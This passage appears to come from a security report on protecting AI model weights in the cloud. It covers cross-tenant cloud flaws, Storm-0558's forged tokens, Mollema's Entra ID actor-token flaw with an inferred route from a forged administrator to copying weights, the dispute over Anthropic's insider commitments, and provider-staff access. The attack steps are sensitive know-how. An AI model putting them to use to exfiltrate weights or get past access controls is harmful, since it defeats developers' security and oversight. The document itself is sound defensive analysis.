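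A network segment that holds weights contains many machines that need no accelerators, such as the gateway engineers enter through, the server that builds software and the proxy in front of an external key manager. These machines hold the credentials that an attack of this speed can steal. AWS offers Dedicated Hosts and Dedicated Instances, which keep other customers off the same server, and the developer can also choose machine types with newer processors. When Hertogh and colleagues checked the catalogues, 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel types and 4 of Google Cloud's 20 Intel types might have run on affected processors. The providers do not publish how many affected machines they still run.

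Sole use of a server also protects against a faster kind of attack, in which a customer breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the host. In July 2026 Google Cloud announced that it was repairing such a flaw, called Januscape, in the virtualisation software on its Intel servers. In August it reported that it had fixed another, which affected both Intel and AMD hosts. An intruder who controls the host can read its memory at full speed, so a model loaded there would be more exposed than it was to L1TF Reloaded. A developer with sole use of a server would be safe unless the intruder could cross from one host to another. Google said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited either flaw.

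### Recent flaws in Google Cloud's managed services

Google Cloud has also confirmed recent cross-tenant flaws in its managed services, including one that directly concerns models. Affected versions of Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for recording and comparing training runs, used storage buckets with predictable names. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could create a bucket with the expected name first and wait for another customer's software to use it. In February 2026 Google warned that this could have allowed an attacker without a login to steal or tamper with models, and to run code in another customer's environment.

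A thief would have obtained usable weights only if the developer had saved them through the tool, and large developers may well use their own software instead. A service perimeter with no exception for outside buckets should have blocked the upload. Google Cloud told customers that they did not need to act, but it put the fix in version 1.133.0 and later and did not explain what that meant for anyone still using an older version.

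Other flaws affected stored code. Dataform manages the programs that transform data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. *CVE-2025-9118* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records that an attacker could use a specially written package file to read and change files in other customers' Dataform repositories. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. In July 2026 Google disclosed another flaw, which could have let an attacker take over other tenants' repositories in Dataform, BigQuery and Colab Enterprise, its notebook service. If code from such a repository runs under a role that can read checkpoints, an attacker who changes the code might be able to use that role, much as with Glue.

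### Why counting published flaws does not rank providers

L1TF Reloaded became public partly because Google and AWS helped the researchers. Both gave them permission and free computing time, and AWS sponsored part of the work, according to CyberScoop. Google paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had given. Hertogh and colleagues argue that providers closed to this kind of research put their users at more risk. The researchers did not test Azure, so their results do not show whether it was vulnerable.

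Rewards also influence which flaws researchers look for. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* list payments of $50,000 to $101,010 for some breaches of its production systems. A provider that offers such sums may have more published flaws than a competitor that offers nothing, even if its own systems are safer.

Many cloud flaws also never enter the public catalogue, whose CVE numbers help customers identify software they need to update. A provider can repair software it runs itself without any action from customers, so it may see little reason to request a number. Orca's account of Superglue gives no CVE number. Google Cloud assigned the number for the 2025 Dataform flaw itself, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-9118* (2025), but several of Google Cloud's 2026 bulletins have none. One of these describes a flaw that could have let an attacker receive another customer's logs by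 recreating, in the attacker's own project, the bucket the customer had chosen for them.

Providers' assurances that nobody exploited a flaw also differ in strength. An attacker who used Superglue to take on a customer's role would have left entries in AWS's logs, so a search of those logs back to 2017 is good evidence that it did not happen. L1TF Reloaded leaves no such entries. Google and AWS knew which machines the researchers were using and when, yet over several months neither company's monitoring detected the attack. An attacker who found the method earlier would probably have gone unnoticed too.

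## When the provider's identity system fails: Storm-0558 and the Entra ID actor-token flaw

The flaws in AWS Glue and in Google Cloud's processors could have let an intruder steal another customer's credentials, whereas a failure in the provider's identity system can let an intruder forge them. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read the email of senior American officials. *One Token to rule them all*, published by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema in September 2025, describes a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, that could have made him an administrator of almost any organisation using it. Neither case involved model weights, but Entra ID also controls who may manage machines, disks and storage on Azure.

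### How signed tokens work

When an engineer or a program logs in to a cloud, the provider's identity service checks a password, security key or certificate and returns a token. The token is a short piece of data that identifies the user, their tenant, the service that may accept it and its expiry time. The identity service signs the token with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so any service that receives the token can check the signature. If the signature is valid, the service allows whatever the named user has permission to do.

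As Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains, this lets servers on different networks check tokens without sharing a constantly changing list of valid ones. But anyone who has the private key can forge a token in any user's name. The forger doesn't need the user's password or security key, because they never have to log in.

Besides verifying the signature, a service must also check that the key may sign for this kind of account and that the token comes from the right tenant. Microsoft's mail system omitted the key check in the Storm-0558 case, and an older Entra ID interface omitted the tenant check in Mollema's.

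The provider's management interface, or control plane, accepts the same kind of token. Administrators can normally reach it over the internet. A request to copy a disk goes to this interface, not to the private network where the disk's machine runs, so the firewall and private endpoints around a segment that holds weights never handle it. An attacker with an administrator's token can also use the interface to rewrite the firewall's rules from outside.

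### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft runs one identity system for personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and another, Entra ID, for organisations. Each has its own signing keys. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for personal accounts. It should not have given access to business mail, and by 2023 it should not have worked at all.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated the intrusion. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. The company had automated the replacement of signing keys for organisations, but its staff still replaced the consumer keys by hand and infrequently. They stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process, and they received no alert that old keys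 were still active.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how a misunderstanding between the company's teams led the business mail system to accept the key. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both identity systems at one address, for developers whose applications served both kinds of account. Its software library for checking tokens verified the signature but not whether the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. The documentation told developers to add this check themselves. When the mail system switched to the shared address in 2022, its developers did not add the check because they assumed the library already performed it.

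From then on, anyone with the 2016 key could forge a token for essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service for organisations. Microsoft does not know how the group discovered this, but suggested it may have been through trial and error.

### Who lost email, and how a customer noticed

Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

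The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had studied which applications normally opened its mailboxes and written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when any other application did. The team noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known break-in. The activity could have been legitimate, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

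Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen ordinary credentials or taken over users' devices. It found only on 26 June that they were using tokens its identity system had never issued. By 3 July it had revoked the key, corrected the mail system and replaced other signing keys.

The State Department's rule depended on a log of every access to a mailbox, which Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence that the Commerce Department did not have. Microsoft turned the log on after the attack but could not supply records of earlier access because it had never collected them. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations with this log examined it closely.

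A developer could watch for weight theft in a similar way. Searching for failed logins would not help, because a forged token produces a log entry that looks like authorised access. But few programs have a reason to open a checkpoint, so an alert whenever an identity not used by those programs reads one should produce fewer false alarms than the State Department's rule for mail. The developer would have to turn on detailed storage logs in advance, and an alert might still come too late if nothing slows the download.

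### The unexplained theft of the key

In September 2023, Microsoft published an apparent explanation of the theft. It said that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory (a crash dump), which contained the key because of a software fault. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging network connected to the internet. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network. Microsoft said it had no logs showing the theft but considered this the most probable route.

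Six months later, Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that a staff mistake had let the key leave the secure environment and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account.

The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the intruders used the device to capture a login token. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key. It considered 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

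This uncertainty matters to customers because Microsoft cannot be sure it has closed a route it has not identified. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group took other keys. *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft's progress report on its security programme, still referred only to the methods the company suspected the group had used.

### The Board's judgement

The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised the company for failing to detect the theft on its own and for leaving its crash-dump explanation uncorrected for months after learning that it was wrong. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were not material. The Board also noted that Russian intelligence had broken into Microsoft's corporate email and source code in a separate attack, which the company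 disclosed in January 2024.

The Board based its case partly on the stronger protections at other large providers. The attackers in Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, sought the code and keys of login systems. Google has since linked Storm-0558 to that group. Google responded to the campaign by recording many of its credentials in a database when it issues them, so a forged one has no matching entry. AWS has customers' programs send each request with a signature that authorises only that action, instead of a token that works for whoever holds it. Oracle gives every tenant its own pair of keys.

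Such designs reduce the damage from a stolen key, but the Board learned about them largely from the providers' own briefings. One of them, checking tokens against a provider's database, is not possible for outside services that rely on the provider for logins. The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better in 2023, but weaker evidence that a developer's weights would be safe from identity failures at another provider.

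### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft now generates, stores and automatically replaces the signing keys for both identity systems in its HSM service, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024). This should prevent another key from staying in use for seven years. The company has also been moving the programs that sign tokens to confidential virtual machines, which use trusted execution environments, to stop an intruder who takes over a signing process from extracting its keys. The consumer signing service had moved by April 2025, and about 95 per cent of Entra ID's signing machines had moved by November.

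Microsoft has also replaced many separate pieces of token-checking code with a standard library. This library checked 90 per cent of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications in April 2025 and more than 94 per cent in November. The rest could matter a great deal, because in 2023 an incomplete check in one application was enough to expose every customer's business mail. The company also says it now compares critical tokens with a record of those it has issued and has divided many of its signing keys so that each covers less.

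Microsoft is also removing secrets that could let an intruder move from one tenant or environment to another. Its *Securing our future* (2026) says this work is 98.7 per cent complete. Overall, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. These are the company's own figures, and the percentage of secrets removed does not show how much an attacker could do with those that remain.

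HSMs and confidential machines protect signing keys from theft, but they cannot stop a service from accepting a properly signed token for a purpose its signature does not cover. An attacker could use the actor-token flaw that Mollema found without stealing any Microsoft key. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw went undetected throughout Microsoft's security programme.

### How Mollema could become an administrator elsewhere

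Microsoft's services often need to contact one another on a user's behalf. Exchange, for example, may have to create a group in the company directory when an administrator asks for one. It can obtain an "Actor token", whose signature confirms that its holder may act for other people. Exchange then puts the Actor token inside a second, unsigned token that names the user. With a single Actor token, Exchange could therefore act as anyone in the tenant for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke the Actor token during that time.

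The arrangement was safe only if ordinary customers could not get these tokens or use them in other tenants. But every tenant with Exchange had an identity for the service, and a tenant's administrator could add a credential to that identity and request an Actor token. In July 2025, Mollema did this in his own test tenant. He then changed the outer token to name a different tenant.

The Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing Entra ID, should have rejected the altered token because the Actor token inside it came from Mollema's tenant. But the API did not compare the Actor token's tenant with the one he was trying to access, so it accepted his claim to be a user in the other tenant and returned that tenant's data.

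To target a tenant, an attacker needed its public identifier and the internal number of any of its users. Entra ID assigned these numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. By impersonating an ordinary user, the attacker could look up the Global Administrators, who hold the most powerful role in a tenant, and then impersonate one of them.

Guest accounts offered a faster route. When a company invites an outsider into its tenant, the guest account includes the outsider's number from their home tenant. An attacker could read that number, enter the home tenant and find more guests there. Mollema calculated that an attacker could, within minutes, collect enough information to take over most of the world's tenants. He expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first, because its consultants are often guests of customers. He tested the individual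 steps only in tenants he was allowed to use.

No customer setting would have prevented the attack. Entra ID's Conditional Access policies can restrict logins by location, device or other conditions, but they did not apply to Actor tokens. Mollema thought the attack probably could not have crossed from the public cloud into Microsoft's national clouds, which use separate signing keys, but he could not test this because he had no access to one.

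### What the victim's logs would have shown

Reading a tenant's directory this way left no trace that its owner could see. Microsoft did not log the Actor tokens it issued, and the Azure AD Graph API did not give customers a record of individual requests. An intruder could have copied users' names and roles and the company's login policies before doing anything visible.

Changes usually left an entry in the tenant's audit log that showed the impersonated administrator's account name but the display name of Exchange or another Microsoft service. This mismatch is a useful clue, and Mollema published a search for it. Before that, a company would probably have mistaken the entry for a real administrator's work.

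Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August it stopped customers from using credentials they had added themselves to obtain Actor tokens for the interface. In September it gave the flaw a public catalogue number, CVE-2025-55241, with the maximum severity score of 10. The Board had urged providers to publish flaws this way even when customers need not act, but Microsoft did not do so for CosmosEscape a year later.

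According to Mollema, Microsoft found no abuse of the flaw in its internal records. He does not say how long the flaw had existed or how far back those records went. Customers could search their own logs for suspicious changes, but could not check whether someone had read their directory without changing it. Mollema also criticised Microsoft for not disclosing how many of its services still use actor tokens.

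### From a forged administrator to weights

Global Administrators control the directory, and Mollema notes that they can also grant themselves rights on Azure subscriptions. The rest of the route, from those rights to a segment that holds model weights, is an inference from what administrators can ordinarily do on Azure. Nobody has demonstrated it.

The flaw gave access only to the older directory interface, so the attacker would first have to create an account, or add a credential to an existing one, and log in normally. They could use the directory to relax any policy that blocked the login. They would then give the account a role on the subscription that holds the weights, and another that permits reading its files. If the storage accepted requests only from the segment's network, they could add their own address to the rule or start a machine inside the segment.

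The attacker could then download the checkpoint, which the storage service would normally decrypt even if it was encrypted with a customer-managed key. They could also copy a serving machine's disk and attach the copy to one of their own machines, or use a management agent to run a program on the serving machine that reads the weights from memory.

Requiring two people to approve access, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do for their weights, might not help if the approval system relies on the same Entra ID tenant. A Global Administrator could create two accounts and make both of them approvers. Approvers' security keys would protect against this only if the directory's administrators could not replace them.

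The table sets out where three stronger defences would interrupt this attack.

| Attacker's step | External key manager | Separate identity tenant for the weights | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become an administrator | No | Yes, if the attacker controls only the company's main tenant; no against Mollema's flaw | No |
| Grant itself a role on the subscription | No | Not once the attacker is an administrator there | No |
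| Change a network rule | No | The same | No |
| Download the stored checkpoint | Only if it refuses the key request | The same | Yes, if the developer encrypted the files before upload |
| Copy a disk and attach it elsewhere | Can refuse the key for the copy | The same | Yes, if the disk holds only encrypted weights |
| Request the key directly | Yes, if its own rules exclude the new account | The same | Yes, if the administrator cannot change the release rule |
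| Run a program on a serving machine | No, the weights are already in memory | The same | Only if the approved software does not allow it |

A separate tenant is most useful against ordinary attacks. Many employees and applications have accounts in a company's main tenant, and an attacker who takes over its administrator account would not automatically have rights in a second tenant. But the flaw Mollema found could be used against each tenant directly. Avoiding guest accounts that link the two tenants would have removed the easiest way to find a user's number, but an attacker could still have guessed one.

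An external key manager helps only if it can distinguish the attacker's requests from those of a server loading the model. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* announced this option in July 2026 for customers who want the hardware holding their keys outside Azure's data centres. Customers must ask Microsoft to enable it, and it covers stored data in services that support customer-managed keys in Managed HSM.

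Attested key release gives the key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software. An attacker impersonating an administrator could start such a machine but would not receive the key on any other. This protection works only if the developer keeps the rule that defines approved software where that administrator account cannot change it. If the rule is an ordinary setting in the same Azure tenant, the attacker could approve a program that copies out the weights.

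A developer with an external key manager can also use the traces the attacker is likely to leave. Creating an administrator, granting a role and changing a network rule should each produce a log entry before the download starts. The developer could set the key manager to refuse all requests after any such change until two employees confirm the change through a system that does not use Entra ID. Servers already running the model could keep running, but a restart during that time would fail.

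## Provider staff and the dispute over Anthropic's hosted weights

Some of a cloud provider's own employees may already have the kind of access that an intruder seeks by forging an administrator's token. In November 2025, people argued publicly about whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised to protect its weights from those employees. The RSP explains how the company manages the most severe risks from its models. Much of the argument was about the meaning of "insider". It also showed how little outsiders know about whether staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could copy Claude's weights.

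### Habryka's argument

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, starts from the claim that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies whose machines hold them. It then cites Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the time. The policy's ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights by a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams".

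Habryka argued that this had to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude was available in many of their regions, so its weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centres. With a senior executive's backing, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines there. It could slightly alter the access logs, or send a newly started copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka thought Anthropic probably had no cameras in the buildings and could not check that the logs it received were accurate. A running model's weights must be readable somewhere, so he expected a competent team to be able to extract them. He took the 2025 confidential-inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a sign that ordinary data centres lacked the necessary protections.

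He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, and he objected that the company had promised something it was not doing. He did not think it had been especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was even good for the world. In a postscript, he added that Microsoft, which had announced that day that it would host Claude, was generally thought to have worse data-centre security than the other two. He said a wider range of attackers might therefore succeed there, but he was not at all confident of this.

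### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the three providers. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's help. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy change addressed the concern.

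Anthropic had made that change on 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced it was applying ASL-3 protections. The change excluded from the standard "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with lasting or temporary access to systems that process weights. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, told Habryka that the change put his scenario out of scope. He added that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners.

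The two replies are compatible. Clinton said that the same standard applied on every cloud, and Karnofsky said that the standard did not cover this attacker anywhere. Anthropic was therefore not publicly claiming to be safe from a provider's executives.

### The meaning of "insider"

Habryka said that everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He argued that if the word included executives at a hosting company, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a competitor without breaking its policy. Karnofsky found the broader meaning natural and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that companies already have reasons to vet these people and keep their numbers small. At this level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about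 terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he did not think a host's executives added much to that risk.

Habryka estimated that his reading excluded 50 to 100 people from the standard and that Karnofsky's excluded 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. He then said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people authorised to access the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to systems that process them.

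This difference determines whether Anthropic's promise covers theft by a data-centre technician who may be able to reach a server running Claude but is not authorised to see its weights. The policy's text excludes him if he counts as an insider at all, but Karnofsky's account of what it meant does not. Habryka pointed out that this account brought many of the providers' staff back within the promise. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not confident of that.

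Anthropic's explanation of the May change supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic says that so few employees could steal a model that they make little difference to the risk, and it does not mention other companies' staff. On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. Removing the executives and technicians of three of the world's largest companies from the list of threats would not have been minor. Habryka therefore has the better case about the wording, although the definition, read literally, gives Karnofsky some support.

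The exclusion may also weaken protection against attackers who are still in scope. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted in May 2025 that criminals often hack an insider and use that person's access. This applies to a provider's employees too, since an outside gang that takes over a host engineer's laptop gains the engineer's permissions.

### What the 2026 policy says

Habryka had suggested that the policy make an explicit exception for major computing providers, use a different word for the excluded group, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky had said he would push for clarification. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the disputed passage.

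Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though the specifics may change. It does not list the attackers those protections cover, define an insider or discuss staff at cloud hosts, so an outsider can no longer test Habryka's charge against the policy's text. Version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) described it as a voluntary framework when introducing version 3.0.

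The new version does discuss insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry. If AI systems become able to automate AI research, it calls for developers to show that even malicious employees "and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security against the strongest plausible thieves, except that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so a developer could use this exception to openly choose not to defend its weights against its hosts. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

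Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 protections should stop but, according to the blog rud.is, still includes corporate espionage. The blog's summary does not specify which group a host's executives belong to, so nine months later Habryka's question seems to have no clear public answer. In the report, Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

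Few outsiders can check any of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now demand an outside review of these reports but has not done so.

### Whether provider staff could take the weights

In an earlier LessWrong discussion, Dave Kasten objected that Habryka was skipping the question of security. Kasten said that cloud customers usually have to trust their provider to some extent and reduce the risk with other technical and organisational controls, and that Habryka had offered no analysis showing those controls were inadequate. As Kasten understood it, Claude's weights ran inside a trusted execution environment that received keys only when needed, in buildings already designed to limit what insiders could do. He added that the same providers ran clouds for top-secret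 US government data, so they presumably knew how to watch their own staff.

Habryka replied that he was accusing Anthropic of breaking a promise, not of choosing poor defences. But he also described the attack he had in mind, in which an executive has someone open a server and copy its memory, or read the weights as they pass between chips. He said Claude ran in ordinary data centres, not only in top-secret ones, and offered a two-to-one bet on what an independent expert would conclude.

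Kasten was right that physical access does not amount to a successful theft. The team would have to find the right machines, reassemble weights spread across many accelerators, move hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed, and keep everyone involved quiet. But Anthropic did not confirm his description of its defences in this exchange. If the weights run on ordinary hardware, a team that controls the host can obtain a usable copy, and the developer cannot prevent this through network rules, permissions or its choice of keys. Neither man had evidence about how Anthropic's hosted machines were set up.

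### Approval tools for support staff

Most provider employees who access a customer's data do so for an ordinary reason, such as fixing a fault the customer has reported. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure lets the customer approve or reject a support engineer's request to see its data. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. The customer has to turn the tool on, and it covers disks and memory dumps from virtual machines, either of which could contain weights.

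Microsoft lists several situations in which Lockbox sends no request. In an emergency, such as a major outage, engineers may act without waiting for the customer's approval. An engineer may also see customer data by accident while working on the platform, for example when capturing network traffic to diagnose a fault. Legal demands for data do not trigger a request either.

Google Cloud's Access Approval requires Google's staff to get a customer's permission before opening its content, and a separate service, Access Transparency, logs what they did and why. Google does not log routine access by its automated systems or any access that the law forbids it to tell the customer about. The customer wants to check Google's staff, but Google produces these logs, as well as the reason codes it attaches to key requests.

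AWS relies less on approvals and says it designed its current servers so that no employee can log in to them or read a customer's memory. That claim covers the servers that run a model, but staff can have other routes to a stored checkpoint. In December 2021, AWS gave its support service's role in customers' accounts permission to read S3 files. It withdrew the permission within about a day, after customers noticed, and said that nobody had used it or could have used it. The role could not have read a checkpoint encrypted with a customer-managed key unless the key's policy allowed it.

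A developer can use these tools to protect its weights by refusing every request that involves a serving machine, starting a new machine instead of letting someone repair the old one, and treating an unexpected request as a warning. But the tools control only access through official support requests, and an employee who can change the host's software or a technician who opens the rack does not have to file one.

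### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

Approving an engineer's access gives limited protection if nobody can judge what the engineer then does. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Government rules barred these engineers from handling the sensitive data themselves, so Microsoft employed "digital escorts", US-based staff with security clearances who entered the engineers' instructions into the department's systems.

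Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to be malicious but could not really tell. An engineer could have supplied a script that appeared to fix a fault but also copied data, and the escort might have run it.

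Microsoft said that the escorts had training, that it logged their work, and that it reviewed requests internally for anything suspicious. It also said it had described the arrangement to the government. But the department's former chief information officer had not known about it, and a spokesman for the agency responsible for the department's technology struggled to find anyone who knew of it. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

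Within days, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. That promise did not cover commercial customers such as AI developers. The episode is a reason for caution about Kasten's point that the providers' government work shows how well they control insiders. For roughly a decade, the department had only weak control over some of the people maintaining its systems, despite its strict rules and great bargaining power, and senior officials did not know. An AI developer would probably find it harder than the department did to learn who maintains its hosts.

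### Known cases of theft

There appears to be no public case of a cloud provider's staff taking a customer's model weights. This is only moderately reassuring, because weights have been worth stealing for just a few years, a provider's employee might copy them without leaving an entry in the customer's logs, and companies that discover a theft may settle it privately.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole trade secrets from one of these providers, but they were Google's own secrets, not a customer's. He took information about the chips, networks and software of Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. He copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. He uploaded most of them between May 2022 and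 spring 2023, and Google did not discover those uploads until December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Ding's method would not work for a checkpoint, since nobody can copy 500 gigabytes through a note-taking program. But the case shows that one employee could avoid detection for months at a company with an excellent reputation for security. He was also taking Google's own documents, which the company had strong reason to guard. A provider has less reason to guard a customer's secrets, although contracts and reputation make up some of the difference.

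In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, stole data that Capital One, an American bank, kept on AWS. The case resembles an attack by provider staff, but Thompson had left AWS years earlier and got in through a badly configured firewall on the bank's side, which others could have found too. The bank could have prevented the theft with its own settings.

Weights have leaked through a partner's staff, though not at a cloud provider. In January 2024, someone posted a compressed copy of a model by the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access was responsible. The copy's watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer trace a leak, did not prevent the copying.

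Anthropic had a smaller incident of the same kind in April 2026. Contractors at its data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, rud.is reports. They could use Mythos Preview, a model not open to the public, for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

### Motive and deterrence

Habryka thought a provider was unlikely to attempt a theft. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He did not explain how he reached these figures. Multiplying them would probably count the chance that such a team exists twice. If only a company with a capable team would try, the two guesses imply a 12 per cent chance of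 an attempt given that such a team exists.

Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners. He did not expect executives to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued on Twitter that a theft would be a felony, could send executives to prison, and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka replied that executives under pressure sometimes commit serious crimes, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

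He also described a near future in which the theft might make sense. In this scenario, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stolen weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. The expected gain is then about 3 per cent of the company's value. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the theft would pay only if being caught cost less than about 30 per cent of that value. The result depends heavily on the chance of detection, which nobody knows. The calculation also leaves out the executives' risk of prison, which they would take for a gain that went mostly to shareholders.

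All three providers have reasons both to protect Anthropic's weights and to want them for themselves. By November 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, and Microsoft had just agreed to invest up to $5 billion. All three also earn money by renting machines to Anthropic. A theft that became public would damage their investment and could drive away other cloud customers, many of whom compete with them in some business. But Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude, Amazon and Microsoft train models of their own, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI.

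Stolen weights might also be less useful to these companies than to most thieves. A provider could not openly sell Claude under another name, because customers and former employees might recognise it. It could study the architecture or use the model to train its own, but it can already learn much by querying Claude as a customer. A deliberate theft by one of the three companies therefore seems unlikely at present.

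This reasoning does not apply to an employee acting alone. A technician who takes a bribe doesn't have to consider his employer's share price, and a government may be able to pressure him through his family. Criminal penalties deter some people, but they did not deter Ding. RAND's experts gave high odds to bribery at an average company, but a cloud provider is probably harder to penetrate. A dishonest employee is a more plausible threat to weights than Habryka's executive, though the employee would have less power to alter logs and silence colleagues.

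### Legal demands

A government can sometimes legally compel a provider's staff to hand over data. In the United States, investigators can obtain a warrant for a customer's files from a cloud company, and under the CLOUD Act this includes files held abroad. A court can also forbid the company from telling the customer. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said this had not happened.

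Such powers exist mainly for criminal and intelligence investigations, and it is unclear how well they would work for a government that simply wanted a model. Since 2017, the guidance for American prosecutors has been to request a business's data from the business itself, where practical, rather than from its cloud provider. A government that wanted weights would therefore have good reason to press the developer first. If it did go to the provider, an external key would protect only the stored checkpoints.

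### Hosting on several clouds

Anthropic offers Claude through all three providers, which gives it more machines and customers and lets it keep serving if one provider fails. But each host that holds a full copy of the weights adds its own staff, buildings and software to the trusted base, and a thief needs to steal the copy from only one host.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three providers has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing the weights through its staff. The chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97 per cent, almost three times the risk with one provider. Over five years, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a single provider.

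The risks are probably not fully independent. A state that wants Claude might try to recruit staff at all three companies, and one faulty accelerator design could expose the weights at all of them. If the three always failed together, using several clouds would add nothing to the 1 per cent yearly risk of using one. The providers are also unlikely to be equally safe. With yearly risks of 0.5, 1 and 3 per cent, the combined risk is about 4.45 per cent, mostly from the weakest provider. A developer that moves from one careful host to three can therefore lose much of the benefit of choosing the first one well.

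Anthropic could limit the damage by placing only some models with each host and keeping its most dangerous ones on fewer machines. This works only if the models have different weights. Anthropic restricts its Mythos 5 model to invited users because of its hacking ability, yet rud.is notes that the more widely available Fable 5 has identical weights and differs in the filters around it. Any provider that holds Fable 5 therefore also holds Mythos 5, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model without its filters.

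## Hardware designed to keep the provider out: AWS Nitro and confidential GPU machines

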